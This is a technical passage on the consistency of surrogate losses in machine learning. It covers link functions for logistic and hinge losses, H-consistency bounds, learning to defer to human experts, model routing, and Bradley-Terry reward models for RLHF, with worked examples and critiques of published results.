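The square root is thus the worst case over all distributions, and the bound can be tighter for a particular distribution. Suppose $\eta$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For a given true excess, the logistic excess is smallest when the classifier errs exactly where $\theta$ is below some threshold $t$. The true excess is then $t^2/2$ and the logistic excess is at least $t^3/6$. At a logistic excess of 0.0001, the true excess is therefore at most 0.0036, compared with 0.014 from the square-root bound.

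### Slow is different from inconsistent

The square-root theorem gives a lower bound on the link function, whereas proofs of inconsistency give lower bounds on the true excess itself. The theorem requires only that, for each small surrogate excess $E$, some model on some distribution has a true excess of at least $c\sqrt{E}$. This bound goes to zero with $E$, so the theorem is compatible with consistency. A proof of inconsistency with a convex link shows that, on one fixed distribution, every model's true excess is at least a value that stays positive as $E$ goes to zero.

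On the 60 per cent message, enough training with the logistic loss brings the true excess to exactly zero. If spam is given double weight, the decision on the 40 per cent message is still wrong even when training reaches the minimum.

### The linear rate of the hinge loss

The hinge loss has no curvature at zero. For scores between −1 and 1, its conditional risk is $1-\theta\alpha$, so the risk falls as the score rises to $\alpha = 1$, however small $\theta$ is. As $\eta$ passes 1/2, the best score jumps from −1 to 1. A model whose score has the wrong sign therefore has a conditional risk at least $\theta$ above the minimum.

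Frongillo and Waggoner prove a linear link for every consistent polyhedral surrogate, meaning one whose loss for each label is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. Such a surrogate has a finite list of outputs that includes an optimal one for every label distribution. Each output on the list is optimal on a polytope of label distributions. Within a polytope, the surrogate and target excesses of any fixed output are linear in the label probabilities, so a constant that works at every corner works throughout the polytope. There are finitely many corners, so the largest of their constants works for all distributions.

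For the hinge loss, the list contains only −1 and 1, and the polytopes are the intervals of $\eta$ from 0 to 1/2 and from 1/2 to 1. At $\eta = 1/2$ no decision is wrong. At the other two corners, a wrong decision has a true excess of 1 and a hinge excess of at least 1, so the constant is 1. (The general formula in the paper, which uses the slope of the loss and the distance from optimal outputs to wrong ones, gives 2.)

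A polyhedral surrogate that is consistent for a true loss therefore has a linear regret bound for that loss. The Crammer-Singer loss and the Lovász hinge are inconsistent for their usual true losses, but each has a linear regret bound for the true loss with which it is consistent.

A linear link does not by itself mean that a model needs fewer examples. According to Frongillo and Waggoner, the surrogate excess typically falls like $1/n$ for smooth losses and like $1/\sqrt n$ for polyhedral ones, where $n$ is the number of examples. The faster rate for smooth losses roughly cancels the advantage that polyhedral losses get from their linear link. With 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, a logistic excess of 0.0001 allows a true excess of up to 0.014, and a hinge excess of 0.01 allows up to 0.01.

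### Smooth losses with a straight middle

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, claim to combine smoothness with a linear link. They keep the loss straight for margins between −1 and 1 and attach smooth tails. With exponential tails, the loss is

$$\varphi(v) = \begin{cases} e^{-1-v}+2, & v<-1,\\ 2-v, & -1\le v\le 1,\\ e^{1-v}, & v>1.\end{cases}$$

The slope is −1 on both sides of each join, so the derivative is continuous. For $\eta$ strictly between 1/2 and 1, the best score is exactly 1 more than under the exponential loss, or 1.203 for the 60 per cent message. Working out the psi-transform gives

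$$\psi(\theta) = \theta + 1 - \sqrt{1-\theta^2},$$

the sum of the transforms of the hinge and exponential losses. Since this is never below $\theta$, the true excess is at most the surrogate excess.

The construction does not contradict the square-root theorems, because it does not meet their conditions. The curvature at zero is zero, so no quadratic term keeps the minimiser there. At $\eta = 1/2$ the conditional risk is flat from −1 to 1, which also rules out the strong convexity that Frongillo and Waggoner require. Curvature at the decision boundary causes the square root in binary classification, and a smooth loss can lack it.

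The straight part has to be wide enough for the linear rate to matter. If it runs from $-\tau$ to $\tau$, the transform becomes $\tau\theta + 1 - \sqrt{1-\theta^2}$, and the linear term is larger only for $\theta$ below about $2\tau$. Mohri and Zhong calculated both excesses for values of $\eta$ between 0.0001 and 0.1 above one half. At $\tau = 0.00001$, the relation between the excesses looked like the square-root relation for the logistic loss, and they concluded that the fast rate is lost. Under the formula, however, the linear rate remains, but only for inputs with $\eta$ within about 0.00001 of one half, which their calculation did not include.

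Smoothness speeds up optimisation. Standard bounds on the distance from the minimum after $T$ steps fall like $1/T$ for smooth convex losses and like $1/\sqrt T$ for non-smooth ones. But no choice of loss can remove the uncertainty in a sample. If 50.5 per cent of recipients consider a message spam, the majority among 10,000 of them is "not spam" about 16 per cent of the time, and following that majority gives a true excess of 0.01.

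For more than two classes, Mohri and Zhong sum the loss over the differences between the true class's score and each other score, and claim the same linear bound. Their proof assumes that one set of scores can give every pair of classes its best difference. This is false for the same reason that the hinge loss fails for AUC. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. With exponential tails, the best differences are 1.01 between classes 1 and 2, 1.34 between 2 and 3, and 1.35 between 1 and 3. But the difference between 1 and 3 has to equal the sum of the other two, which is 2.35.

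The actual minimum is at scores of about $(1.370, 1.322, 0)$. The scores $(1.347, 1.347, 0)$ have a surrogate excess of only 0.0003, and a tiny increase in the second score makes class 2 the decision. The true excess is then 0.01, about thirty times the surrogate excess, although under the theorem it cannot exceed the surrogate excess. A different constant would not repair the bound. If the third probability stays at 0.2 and the gap $\theta$ between the other two shrinks, the surrogate excess of such a tie is about $3.2\,\theta^2$ while the true excess is $\theta$, so the true excess again scales as the square root of the surrogate excess. The tails are curved, and through the third class this curvature keeps the scores of the first two close together. The theorem for structured outputs uses the same step and covers this case, so it fails too.

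Mohri and Zhong also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 after corrupting 20 to 60 per cent of the labels, mostly on ambiguous images. Classifiers trained with their loss were 1.0 to 2.7 percentage points more accurate than those trained with cross-entropy. With ten classes, a linear link cannot explain the gain. They attribute it to the constant slope of the loss on misclassified and borderline examples, which makes training less likely to shift the decision boundary to fit wrong labels.

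### A linear filter that gets most decisions backwards

The remaining failures occur even when the surrogate risk is as low as the model class allows. Suppose a filter gives each message the score $wx+b$, where $x$ measures how many more links the message has than average.

| Messages | Share | $x$ | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 45 per cent | 0.05 | Spam |
| Ordinary wanted mail | 45 per cent | −0.05 | Not spam |
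| Wanted newsletters | 5 per cent | 1 | Not spam |
| Fraudulent letters | 5 per cent | −1 | Spam |

The best linear filter has a positive $w$ and $b = 0$. It misclassifies only the newsletters and fraudulent letters, so its error rate is 10 per cent. The hinge loss has its unique minimum at $w = -1$ and $b = 0$, where the error rate is 90 per cent.

Other convex losses do no better. Changing the sign of $x$ and swapping the two labels leaves the table as it is, so for a convex margin loss $b = 0$ is always among the best choices. The surrogate risk is then $0.9\,\varphi(0.05w) + 0.1\,\varphi(-w)$, and its slope at $w = 0$ is

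$$(0.9\times 0.05 - 0.1)\,\varphi'(0) = -0.055\,\varphi'(0).$$

Every consistent convex margin loss has $\varphi'(0) < 0$, so the risk falls as $w$ moves below zero. The rare messages outweigh the ordinary mail because their $x$ is twenty times as large, and a convex loss keeps growing as a mistake gets larger. The non-convex $\rho$-margin loss with $\rho = 1$ avoids this problem. At $w = 20$ its risk is 0.1, the lowest possible, and the filter classifies all the ordinary mail correctly.

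More data would not help, since the calculation already uses the whole distribution. A richer model would help, because $x$ determines the label, so the Bayes risk is zero.

*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David et al., 2012) shows a limit on what convex surrogates can guarantee for linear classifiers. If the best linear classifier has an error rate of $\nu$, counting correct decisions with a margin below $M$ as errors, the guaranteed error rate can be no lower than the order of $\nu/M$. In the example, $\nu = 0.1$ and $M = 0.05$, so the ratio is 2, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio found a similar limit at about the same time. They also gave an efficient algorithm that improves the bound by a factor of about $\log(1/M)$, but it returns a non-linear classifier.

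### When the inconsistent loss wins

In 2013 Long and Servedio compared a consistent loss with an inconsistent one. They built a series of data sources that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. On these sources, the error with the inconsistent Crammer-Singer loss went to zero, while the error with a multiclass relative of the logistic loss, which is consistent, stayed above a positive constant. They supported this with proofs and experiments. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* cites the experiments as evidence that an inconsistent loss can do significantly better.

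Three messages are enough to reproduce the effect with another consistent loss. Wanted mail has $x = -1$, advertising $x = 0$ and fraud $x = 1$. The classes are equally common, and each class's score must be a straight line in $x$. With the scores $(-2x,\ 1,\ 2x)$, the correct class always scores at least 1 higher than the others, so the Crammer-Singer loss is zero. Since this loss is never below the zero-one loss, every minimiser classifies all three correctly.

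The Lee-Lin-Wahba hinge loss is Bayes consistent and requires the scores to sum to zero. The loss is zero only if every wrong class scores at most −1, which means the correct class scores at least 2. The advertising score would then have to be at most −1 at both ends and at least 2 in the middle, which is impossible for a straight line. When the loss is minimized, the advertising score is −1 everywhere, so the model never predicts advertising and its error rate is one third.

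Here the Crammer-Singer loss has the property that Long and Servedio named realisable $H$-consistency. It requires convergence to the best function in a class $H$, but only on distributions where some function in $H$ makes no errors. The property does not help when labels are noisy and no label has a majority. A designer can sometimes get both this property and Bayes consistency. Cross-entropy is Bayes consistent, and on the three messages it approaches zero as the scores $(-2x,\ 1,\ 2x)$ are multiplied by a growing factor.

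Mingyuan Zhang and Shivani Agarwal replied in 2020 that the fault lies in the choice of scoring functions. Scores do not have to be linear to produce linear boundaries between classes. Zhang and Agarwal use piecewise linear scores with no more parameters than the linear ones. In the example, this means replacing each class's score with its lead over the highest-scoring other class. The advertising score becomes $1-2|x|$, which is 1 in the middle and −1 at both ends, and every decision stays the same.

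They worked with one-versus-all losses, which treat each class as a separate binary problem. With the hinge, the loss is zero if the right class scores at least 1 and the others at most −1. The new scores achieve this on all three messages. If the scores are straight lines, the best advertising score is again −1 everywhere. On this account, Long and Servedio's result is less an argument against consistent losses than against pairing them with scores that cannot reach the values needed to minimize the loss.

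### H-consistency bounds and the minimisability gap

H-consistency bounds try to build the model class into the guarantee. Let $R^*(H)$ and $R_\varphi^*(H)$ be the lowest true and surrogate risks in the class. A bound of this type has the form

$$R(f) - R^*(H) + M(H) \ \le\ \Gamma\big(R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*(H) + M_\varphi(H)\big)$$

for every $f$ in $H$ and every distribution, where $\Gamma$ is concave and non-decreasing. The additional terms are the minimisability gaps. For the surrogate,

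$$M_\varphi(H) = R_\varphi^*(H) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{h\in H} C_{\eta(X)}(h(X))\Big],$$

and $M(H)$ is the same quantity for the true loss. The gap compares the best single function in the class with what the class could achieve if it were allowed to use a different function at every input.

In the filter example, some linear function gives any chosen message any chosen score, so the pointwise minimum is zero for both losses. The gaps therefore equal the best risks in the class, 0.945 for the hinge loss and 0.1 for the zero-one loss. The link for the hinge loss is $\Gamma(t) = t$, so at the hinge minimum the bound limits the difference between the error rate and the lowest in the class to $0.945 - 0.1 = 0.845$. The actual difference is 0.8. The bound is correct and nearly tight, but it doesn't rule out the failure. An H-consistency bound proves H-consistency only if the gaps are small enough.

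Mao and colleagues call a class complete if its scores at each input can take every real value. For such a class, the bound reduces to the ordinary bound on the true excess, applied to functions in $H$. This is because the terms $-R^*(H) + M(H)$ add up to minus the average pointwise minimum, which in a complete class is minus the Bayes risk, and the surrogate terms simplify in the same way. Writing the bound with gaps is still useful because it separates the error that training can remove from the error that comes with the class.

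If a class's scores cannot exceed $B$ in absolute value, with $B$ below 1, the lowest conditional hinge risk is $1 - B\theta$ instead of $1-\theta$. A wrong decision at an input then raises the conditional hinge risk by at least $B\theta$ above this minimum, so the link is $\Gamma(t) = t/B$. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* proves bounds that depend on such limits on the scores, for linear models and for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

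Both gaps vanish when $H$ contains all measurable functions. Mao and colleagues say they also vanish in the realisable case, which they consider relevant to complex neural networks. This requires the problem to be realisable for the surrogate as well as for the zero-one loss. In the example with three messages, linear scores separate the classes perfectly, so the zero-one gap is zero, but the gap for the Lee-Lin-Wahba hinge is 1.

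### How far the bounds reach deep networks

Marchant and colleagues say they focus on Bayes consistency because H-consistency studies generally rely on linear models or one-layer networks. They consider applying H-consistency to the complex models used in practice an open challenge.

Strictly speaking, the square-root bound that Mao and colleagues prove for cross-entropy holds for networks of any depth if the last layer adds a free constant to each label's score. Those constants let the network produce any vector of scores at any single input, whatever the layers below do, so the model class is complete. It also treats all labels alike, which is the other condition in their multiclass theorems.

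Marchant and colleagues have a point. For a complete class, the bound is the ordinary one, and only the gap depends on the network. Calculating the gap requires the label probabilities at every input, which nobody knows for real images or text. The gap is defined on the whole population, so a perfect fit to the training set does not make it zero. A network large enough to approximate the best scores closely has a small gap, but the theory for unrestricted models already describes such a network well.

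Even when the gap is known, the guarantee can be weak. Suppose a binary classifier has a logistic loss of 0.02 on a large held-out set. Its surrogate excess is then at most about 0.02, and the square-root bound limits the true excess to 0.2. But the logistic loss divided by $\ln 2$ is never below the zero-one loss, so the error rate is at most 0.029, and the designer could also measure it directly by counting errors on the held-out set.

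Marchant and colleagues understate how much restricted model classes matter for their own application. The critics in their image experiments are linear, and a linear critic can have a large gap even on top of a deep network. A surrogate that is consistent for unrestricted critics may therefore still choose a poor linear one. The H-consistency studies they cite cover classification, ranking, abstention and structured prediction, but not disagreement discrepancy.

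## Training a model to hand decisions to a person

In learning to defer, a system either classifies a case itself or passes it to an expert, usually a person, and the true loss counts the errors of whoever decides. Let $h(x)$ be the classifier's label and $M$ the expert's label, and let $r(x)$ be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not. The loss is

$$\mathbf 1\{h(X)\neq Y\}\,\mathbf 1\{r(X)=0\} + \mathbf 1\{M\neq Y\}\,\mathbf 1\{r(X)=1\}.$$

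Suppose the spam filter can send a message to a reviewer, who also sees the recipient's account history. At an input $x$, predicting class $y$ is wrong with probability $1-\eta_y$, where $\eta_y$ is the probability of that class. Deferring is wrong with probability $1-a$, where $a = P(M=Y\mid x)$ is the reviewer's accuracy on such messages. The optimal rule is therefore to defer when

$$a \ge \max_y \eta_y,$$

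and otherwise to predict the most probable class. (At equality, both choices are optimal.) If the reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time, the filter should decide a message that 90 per cent of recipients consider spam and pass on one that 70 per cent consider spam.

### Deferral as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the first consistent surrogate for this problem with more than two classes. Their model has $K+1$ scores, one for each class and one for deferral, and takes the action with the highest score. If $q$ denotes the softmax probabilities and $\bot$ stands for deferral, the loss is

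$$-\ln q_y - \mathbf 1\{m=y\}\ln q_\bot.$$

The first term rewards the correct label, and the second rewards deferral whenever the reviewer is right. Averaging over labels and reviewer's answers gives the conditional surrogate risk

$$-\sum_y \eta_y\ln q_y - a\ln q_\bot.$$

This is a cross-entropy whose weights add up to $1+a$. As with the class-weighted filter, the best probabilities are proportional to the weights:

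$$q_y^* = \frac{\eta_y}{1+a},\qquad q_\bot^* = \frac{a}{1+a}.$$

The common denominator does not affect the order, so deferral has the highest probability exactly when the optimal rule defers. For the 90 per cent message, the probabilities are 0.5 for spam, 0.056 for not spam and 0.444 for deferral. For the 70 per cent message, they are 0.389, 0.167 and 0.444. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) applies the same calculation to an expert whose accuracy changes over time, replacing $a$ with the accuracy at each time step.

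A link function follows from comparing two actions. Let $w_b$ be the weight of the best action and $w_i$ the weight of the action taken, so that the true excess is $w_b - w_i$. The surrogate excess is smallest when the two actions tie, and is then

$$w_b\ln\frac{2w_b}{w_b+w_i} + w_i\ln\frac{2w_i}{w_b+w_i} \ \ge\ \frac{(w_b-w_i)^2}{2(w_b+w_i)}.$$

Neither weight exceeds 1, so the true excess is at most twice the square root of the surrogate excess. Jensen's inequality extends this bound from single inputs to averages over inputs.

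### When the surrogate compares entropy with error

An earlier approach, by David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel, averages the classifier's loss and the expert's loss according to the probability $\rho$ that the model gives to deferring. Mozannar and Sontag wrote a version for many classes,

$$(1-\rho)(-\ln p_y) + \rho\,\mathbf 1\{m\neq y\},$$

where $p$ is a softmax over the $K$ classes only, and proved that it is inconsistent. For any $\rho$ below 1, the best class probabilities are the true ones, and the classifier's expected loss is then the entropy of the label, $-\sum_y\eta_y\ln\eta_y$. What remains is linear in $\rho$, so the system defers when the entropy exceeds the reviewer's error rate. It should instead compare the reviewer's error rate with that of the best prediction.

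The table assumes two classes and a reviewer who is wrong on 20 per cent of messages of every kind.

| Probability of the likelier class | Error of the best prediction | Entropy | Optimal action | Action at the surrogate minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.135 | Predict | Predict |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.325 | Predict | Defer |
| 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.471 | Predict | Defer |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.611 | Defer | Defer |

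The system defers wrongly on every message for which the best prediction has an error rate between about 5 and 20 per cent. It never predicts when it should defer, because $-\ln\eta_y$ is at least $1-\eta_y$, so the entropy is never below the error of the best prediction. On the 90 per cent message the true excess is 0.1, and $\rho$ stays at or above one half unless the surrogate excess reaches about 0.063. All near-optimal outputs are therefore wrong, and the lower bound with a convex link applies.

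Mozannar and Sontag also tested a version of this loss on CIFAR-10, with simulated experts who labelled the first $k$ classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. For $k$ up to 7, the system almost never deferred and its accuracy stayed at 90.4 per cent, while the consistent surrogate reached 96.5 per cent at $k=7$. They present this as an effect of inconsistency, but the theory predicts too much deferral. They attribute the low deferral to the network's loss on the training labels going to zero while the expert's does not, which is a form of overfitting. Their implementation also trained the classifier separately and assigned a loss of about 2.3 to an expert's mistake instead of 1, so the test is weak evidence about the loss in the proof.

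In 2019, Chenri Ni and colleagues studied a related problem, in which a model can reject a case for a fixed penalty. They showed that a family of surrogates with separate scores for predicting and rejecting cannot be consistent when there are more than two classes.

### A weight that defers everything

Mozannar and Sontag's code can also multiply the first term of their surrogate by a weight $w$ on examples that the expert gets right. A weight below 1 shifts the classifier's training toward the examples that the expert gets wrong. Verma and Nalisnick (*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, 2022) note that the surrogate is inconsistent for every $w \neq 1$.

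If the reviewer has the same accuracy $a$ on every class, the weight of class $y$ in the conditional risk becomes $\eta_y\big(1-(1-w)a\big)$. With $w = 1/2$ and $a = 0.8$, this is $0.6\,\eta_y$, which is always less than 0.8, the weight of deferral. The system then sends the reviewer every message, including those that all recipients consider spam. At $w = 1/2$, the same happens with any reviewer who is right more than two thirds of the time.

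In the CIFAR-10 experiment, however, $w=1/2$ gave higher accuracy than $w=1$ for every $k$ from 1 to 9, with 99.0 against 97.7 per cent at $k=9$. On any given image, the simulated expert is either always right or guessing, so halving the weight does not lead to a wrong decision at the minimum of the loss. It may help, because when both the classifier and the expert can be certain, the consistent surrogate gives each a probability of one half, and the smaller weight breaks this tie in favour of the expert, who is perfect on such images.

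### Estimating how often the expert is right

A hospital or a moderation team may also want to know how reliable the expert is on a particular case. At the minimum of the extra-class surrogate, $q_\bot = a/(1+a)$, so the expert's accuracy $a$ can be estimated as $q_\bot/(1-q_\bot)$. For the messages above, this is $0.444/0.556$, which recovers the accuracy of 0.8. But the softmax allows $q_\bot$ to exceed one half before training reaches the minimum, and the estimate is then greater than 1.

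Verma and Nalisnick tested this on CIFAR-10 with an expert who was right 75 per cent of the time on five classes and 20 per cent on the other five. The estimate of the expert's accuracy exceeded 1 on 39.4 per cent of test images. They capped these estimates at 1, which implies that the expert cannot be wrong on those images. After capping, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was 7.58 percentage points.

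Their alternative trains a separate binary classifier for each class and another to predict whether the expert is right. Minimizing the logistic loss gives each class the probability $\eta_y$ and deferral the probability $a$, so comparing them reproduces the optimal rule. This surrogate is also consistent, and it reduced the gap to 3.01 points. Its disadvantage is that the class probabilities need not add up to 1.

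### Why more experts can make the system worse

With several experts, the optimal rule is to defer to the most accurate one if that expert is at least as likely to be right as the best prediction. The extra-class surrogate gets one more score per expert and rewards every expert who is right. It remains consistent. (A mixture loss for several experts, by Hemmer and colleagues, does not have this property, as Rajeev Verma and colleagues showed.)

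Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, trained a small network on ImageNet with simulated experts on dogs. Each expert was 85 per cent accurate on its own five breeds and 75 per cent accurate on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Adding experts could only improve the best possible system, but in the experiment the accuracy of both the classifier and the whole system fell as experts were added.

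They attribute the damage to the denominator in the best probabilities, which becomes 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. With ten reviewers of accuracy 0.8, the probability of "spam" for the 90 per cent message falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and that of deferring to any one reviewer falls to 0.089. However, the difference between their scores stays at $\ln(0.9/0.8)$, and the smallest surrogate excess at which the system can defer wrongly stays at about 0.003. The flattening therefore does not weaken the population guarantee, so the damage must arise in training.

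*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this can happen. If six of eight experts are right on an example, the loss has seven terms instead of one, and its gradients grow accordingly. Examples on which experts agree tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them and neglects cases where the choice to defer is close.

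Researchers had already seen underfitting with a single expert who charges a fee. In Mozannar and Sontag's general surrogate for unequal costs, a fee of $c$ gives every wrong class a weight of $c$ whenever the expert is wrong. With 1,000 classes and a fee of 0.05, the wrong classes then have a total weight of about 50, and the right class has a weight of 1.05. The classes are still ordered correctly at the minimum, but a network has to learn that order from a very weak signal.

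To limit the number of terms, Liu and colleagues use a loss they call PiCCE, which rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who are right. They prove it consistent, but it is not convex and can have poor local minima. Suppose no class has a probability above one half, one reviewer is right on 60 per cent of messages, and another is right on the same messages and a further 20 per cent. If the first reviewer starts with the higher score, the loss rewards the second only on the further 20 per cent, and training can settle with the weaker reviewer still scored higher. The surrogate excess there is 0.45, so training has failed to minimise the loss, which does not contradict consistency. In a synthetic test by Montreuil and colleagues, a model trained with PiCCE never chose a rare specialist on examples where other experts were also right.

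Montreuil and colleagues instead use a softmax for the classes and an independent probability for each expert. They used several methods to train models on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose skills overlapped. The table gives the whole system's accuracy in per cent.

| Method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates for classes and experts | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
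| Classifier without experts | 91.0 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| PiCCE | 85.8 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 | 82.7 | 78.3 |

The asymmetric softmax, proposed earlier by Yuzhou Cao and colleagues, has the right minimum, but its expert estimates depend on the class scores. A surrogate by Mao and colleagues with consistency guarantees reached only 70.3 per cent, and its gradient is weak when the model gives little probability to any acceptable action. These are the inventors' own comparisons, but they show that consistency ensures little about a particular training run.

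Montreuil and colleagues' claim of a theoretical advantage is less convincing. They bound the true excess by a constant times the square root of the surrogate excess, and with a fixed weight per expert the constant does not grow with the number of experts. They contrast it with a constant of $\sqrt{2(J+1)}$ for the extra-class surrogate with $J$ experts. But the comparison of two actions above gives that surrogate a constant of 2 for any $J$, because the comparison does not involve the other experts.

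### Small models and small data sets

A designer can also train a classifier, train a second model to predict whether the expert is right, and compare the two models' confidence to decide whether the classifier or the expert should answer. This is consistent, but it can waste data and capacity. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Mozannar and Sontag measured 62.3 per cent accuracy for this method and 70.1 per cent for their surrogate. They attribute the difference to training two networks instead of one. In another test, they simulated an expert by sampling from real people's labels. The expert alone was right 95.2 per cent of the time, the separately trained system 95.1 per cent and the jointly trained one 96.3 per cent.

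A model too small to fit all the data should defer to the expert on the examples the expert handles well. Mozannar and Sontag tested linear models on 200 randomly generated problems, each with two groups of examples and an expert on one of them. With $w=0$, which removes the classification term wherever the expert is right, their system was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the separately trained one. With the consistent choice $w=1$, it did no better than separate training. The method of Montreuil and colleagues also trains its classifier on every example regardless of the experts, so a small classifier cannot specialise in the examples the experts handle badly.

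The mixture loss, despite its inconsistency, is realisably consistent for linear models and neural networks, meaning that if some system in the class makes no errors, minimising the loss finds one. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) constructs surrogates for several experts that have this property as well as Bayes consistency and H-consistency bounds. It also notes that in deferral the minimisability gap may remain even when a perfect system exists. The extra-class surrogate shows why. When the right class and the expert are both certain to be correct, the loss reaches its minimum of $2\ln 2$ by giving each a probability of one half. Scaling up a perfect model's scores brings ordinary cross-entropy to zero, but here it moves the probabilities away from one half and raises the loss.

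### Routing between language models

The expert can also be a larger model. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) lets a model hand over only part of an output and gives consistent surrogates for deferring individual tokens and for deferring once. In *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026), Liu, Regol and colleagues train several classifiers together with a router that chooses among them. The true loss is the error plus the cost of the chosen model. In their language-model experiments, each classifier reads an embedding of the answer from a different pretrained model, and larger models cost more to run.

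Their surrogate averages the classifiers' losses, weighted by the router's probabilities, like the inconsistent mixture loss, but it is consistent because it replaces cross-entropy with a hinge loss of the Lee-Lin-Wahba type. The lowest conditional risk of this hinge loss is exactly $K/(K-1)$ times the error of the best prediction, and the surrogate multiplies the running cost by the same factor. The router therefore compares classifiers by error plus cost, as it should, whereas the mixture loss compares entropy with error. With $T$ classifiers, the true excess is at most $T(K-1)$ times the surrogate excess.

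Another linear bound holds for cascades, which call the models in order of cost and decide after each answer whether to stop. The proof assumes that the earlier answers give no further information about the label once the input and the current answer are known. This assumption holds if the models are deterministic and every classifier sees the whole prompt.

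## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Developers use people's judgements to train chat models, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score responses, and the developers then train the chat model to produce responses that score highly.

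Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(y)$ is the reward of response $y$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

When an annotator chooses $y$ over $y'$, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for that choice, $\ln\big(1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}\big)$. This is the logistic loss, with the difference between the two rewards as the margin. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, so comparisons can identify only reward differences, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

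The chat model is a policy $\pi$, which gives each possible response a probability. Its training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this step and the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. For an unrestricted policy, the maximum is at $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) solves this equation for the reward, which gives $\lambda\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant, and puts the result into the logistic loss. The policy can then learn from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

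### What the reward is for

Whether the logistic loss is consistent depends on the true loss. If the aim is to predict how annotators will choose between two given responses, it is consistent, because the reward difference that minimizes it reproduces the choice probability. If the aim is to follow the majority, the logistic loss gives the right order for two responses but can fail with three. If the aim is the highest average utility, where utility measures how much a person values a response, it can fail with only two.

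Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer response A by 0.1 units of utility, 40 per cent prefer B by 1 unit, and all of them report their preference without noise. The fitted reward is higher for A by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$, but B has the higher average utility, by $0.4\times 1 - 0.6\times 0.1 = 0.34$. The policy step magnifies this mistake. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and the reference policy gives both responses equally often, the trained policy gives A 98 per cent of the time.

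The definition of consistency applies here if the label is an annotator's utilities. The true loss is then the utility the annotator forgoes, while the surrogate depends only on which response the annotator prefers. The conditional surrogate risk is the same as for the message that 60 per cent of recipients consider spam, so reversing the ranking raises it by about 0.020. Every reward model with a surrogate excess below that amount ranks A first, and the explicit convex link gives a lower bound on the true excess that tends to 0.34. The logistic loss is therefore Bayes inconsistent for average utility.

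Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe a more realistic case in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer responses that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The few users who need the grant lose far more from the omission than the others gain, but the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that leave it out.

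Average utility is a contestable aim. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an argument for average utility in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Each person's choices determine that person's rewards only up to a constant, and under weak conditions only a weighted sum of the rewards ranks responses independently of those constants. They use equal weights but consider the choice of weights a matter of social policy.

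### Strength of preference is missing from the data

Now suppose that 60 per cent prefer A by 1 unit and 40 per cent prefer B by 0.1. The comparisons are the same as before, but A is better by 0.56 on average. A method that uses only comparisons has to treat the two populations alike. Always showing A loses 0.34 in the original population, and always showing B loses 0.56 in the new one. The larger of the two losses is smallest when the method shows B about 38 per cent of the time, which loses 0.21 in both populations.

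Training on the same comparisons with a different loss cannot fix this failure, because the comparisons do not determine the right answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can recover the order of average utilities for every population, even from unlimited noise-free comparisons. Changing a badly chosen loss does help when the data are sufficient to determine the right answer. For example, removing the weights from class-weighted cross-entropy makes it consistent for the zero-one loss.

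Noise can help, because a person who is nearly indifferent will choose less predictably. If everyone in the original population follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities, the larger group chooses A 52 per cent of the time and the smaller group 27 per cent. Then A wins 42 per cent of all comparisons, and the reward correctly favours B. But if the annotators choose as though their utilities were 20 times as large, A wins 53 per cent and the reward is wrong again. Noise does not solve the problem in general, because Shirali and colleagues prove that for any continuous model of choice, with at least two responses and two types of user, anonymous comparisons do not determine the ranking by average utility.

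The remedy is to ask annotators how much better one response is than the other. A squared-error fit to their answers learns the average difference, which is 0.34 in favour of B. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with another and collected more than 25,000 judgements. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This comparison favours the first model, because it was trained on the quantity it had to predict. Labellers said each judgement took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer.

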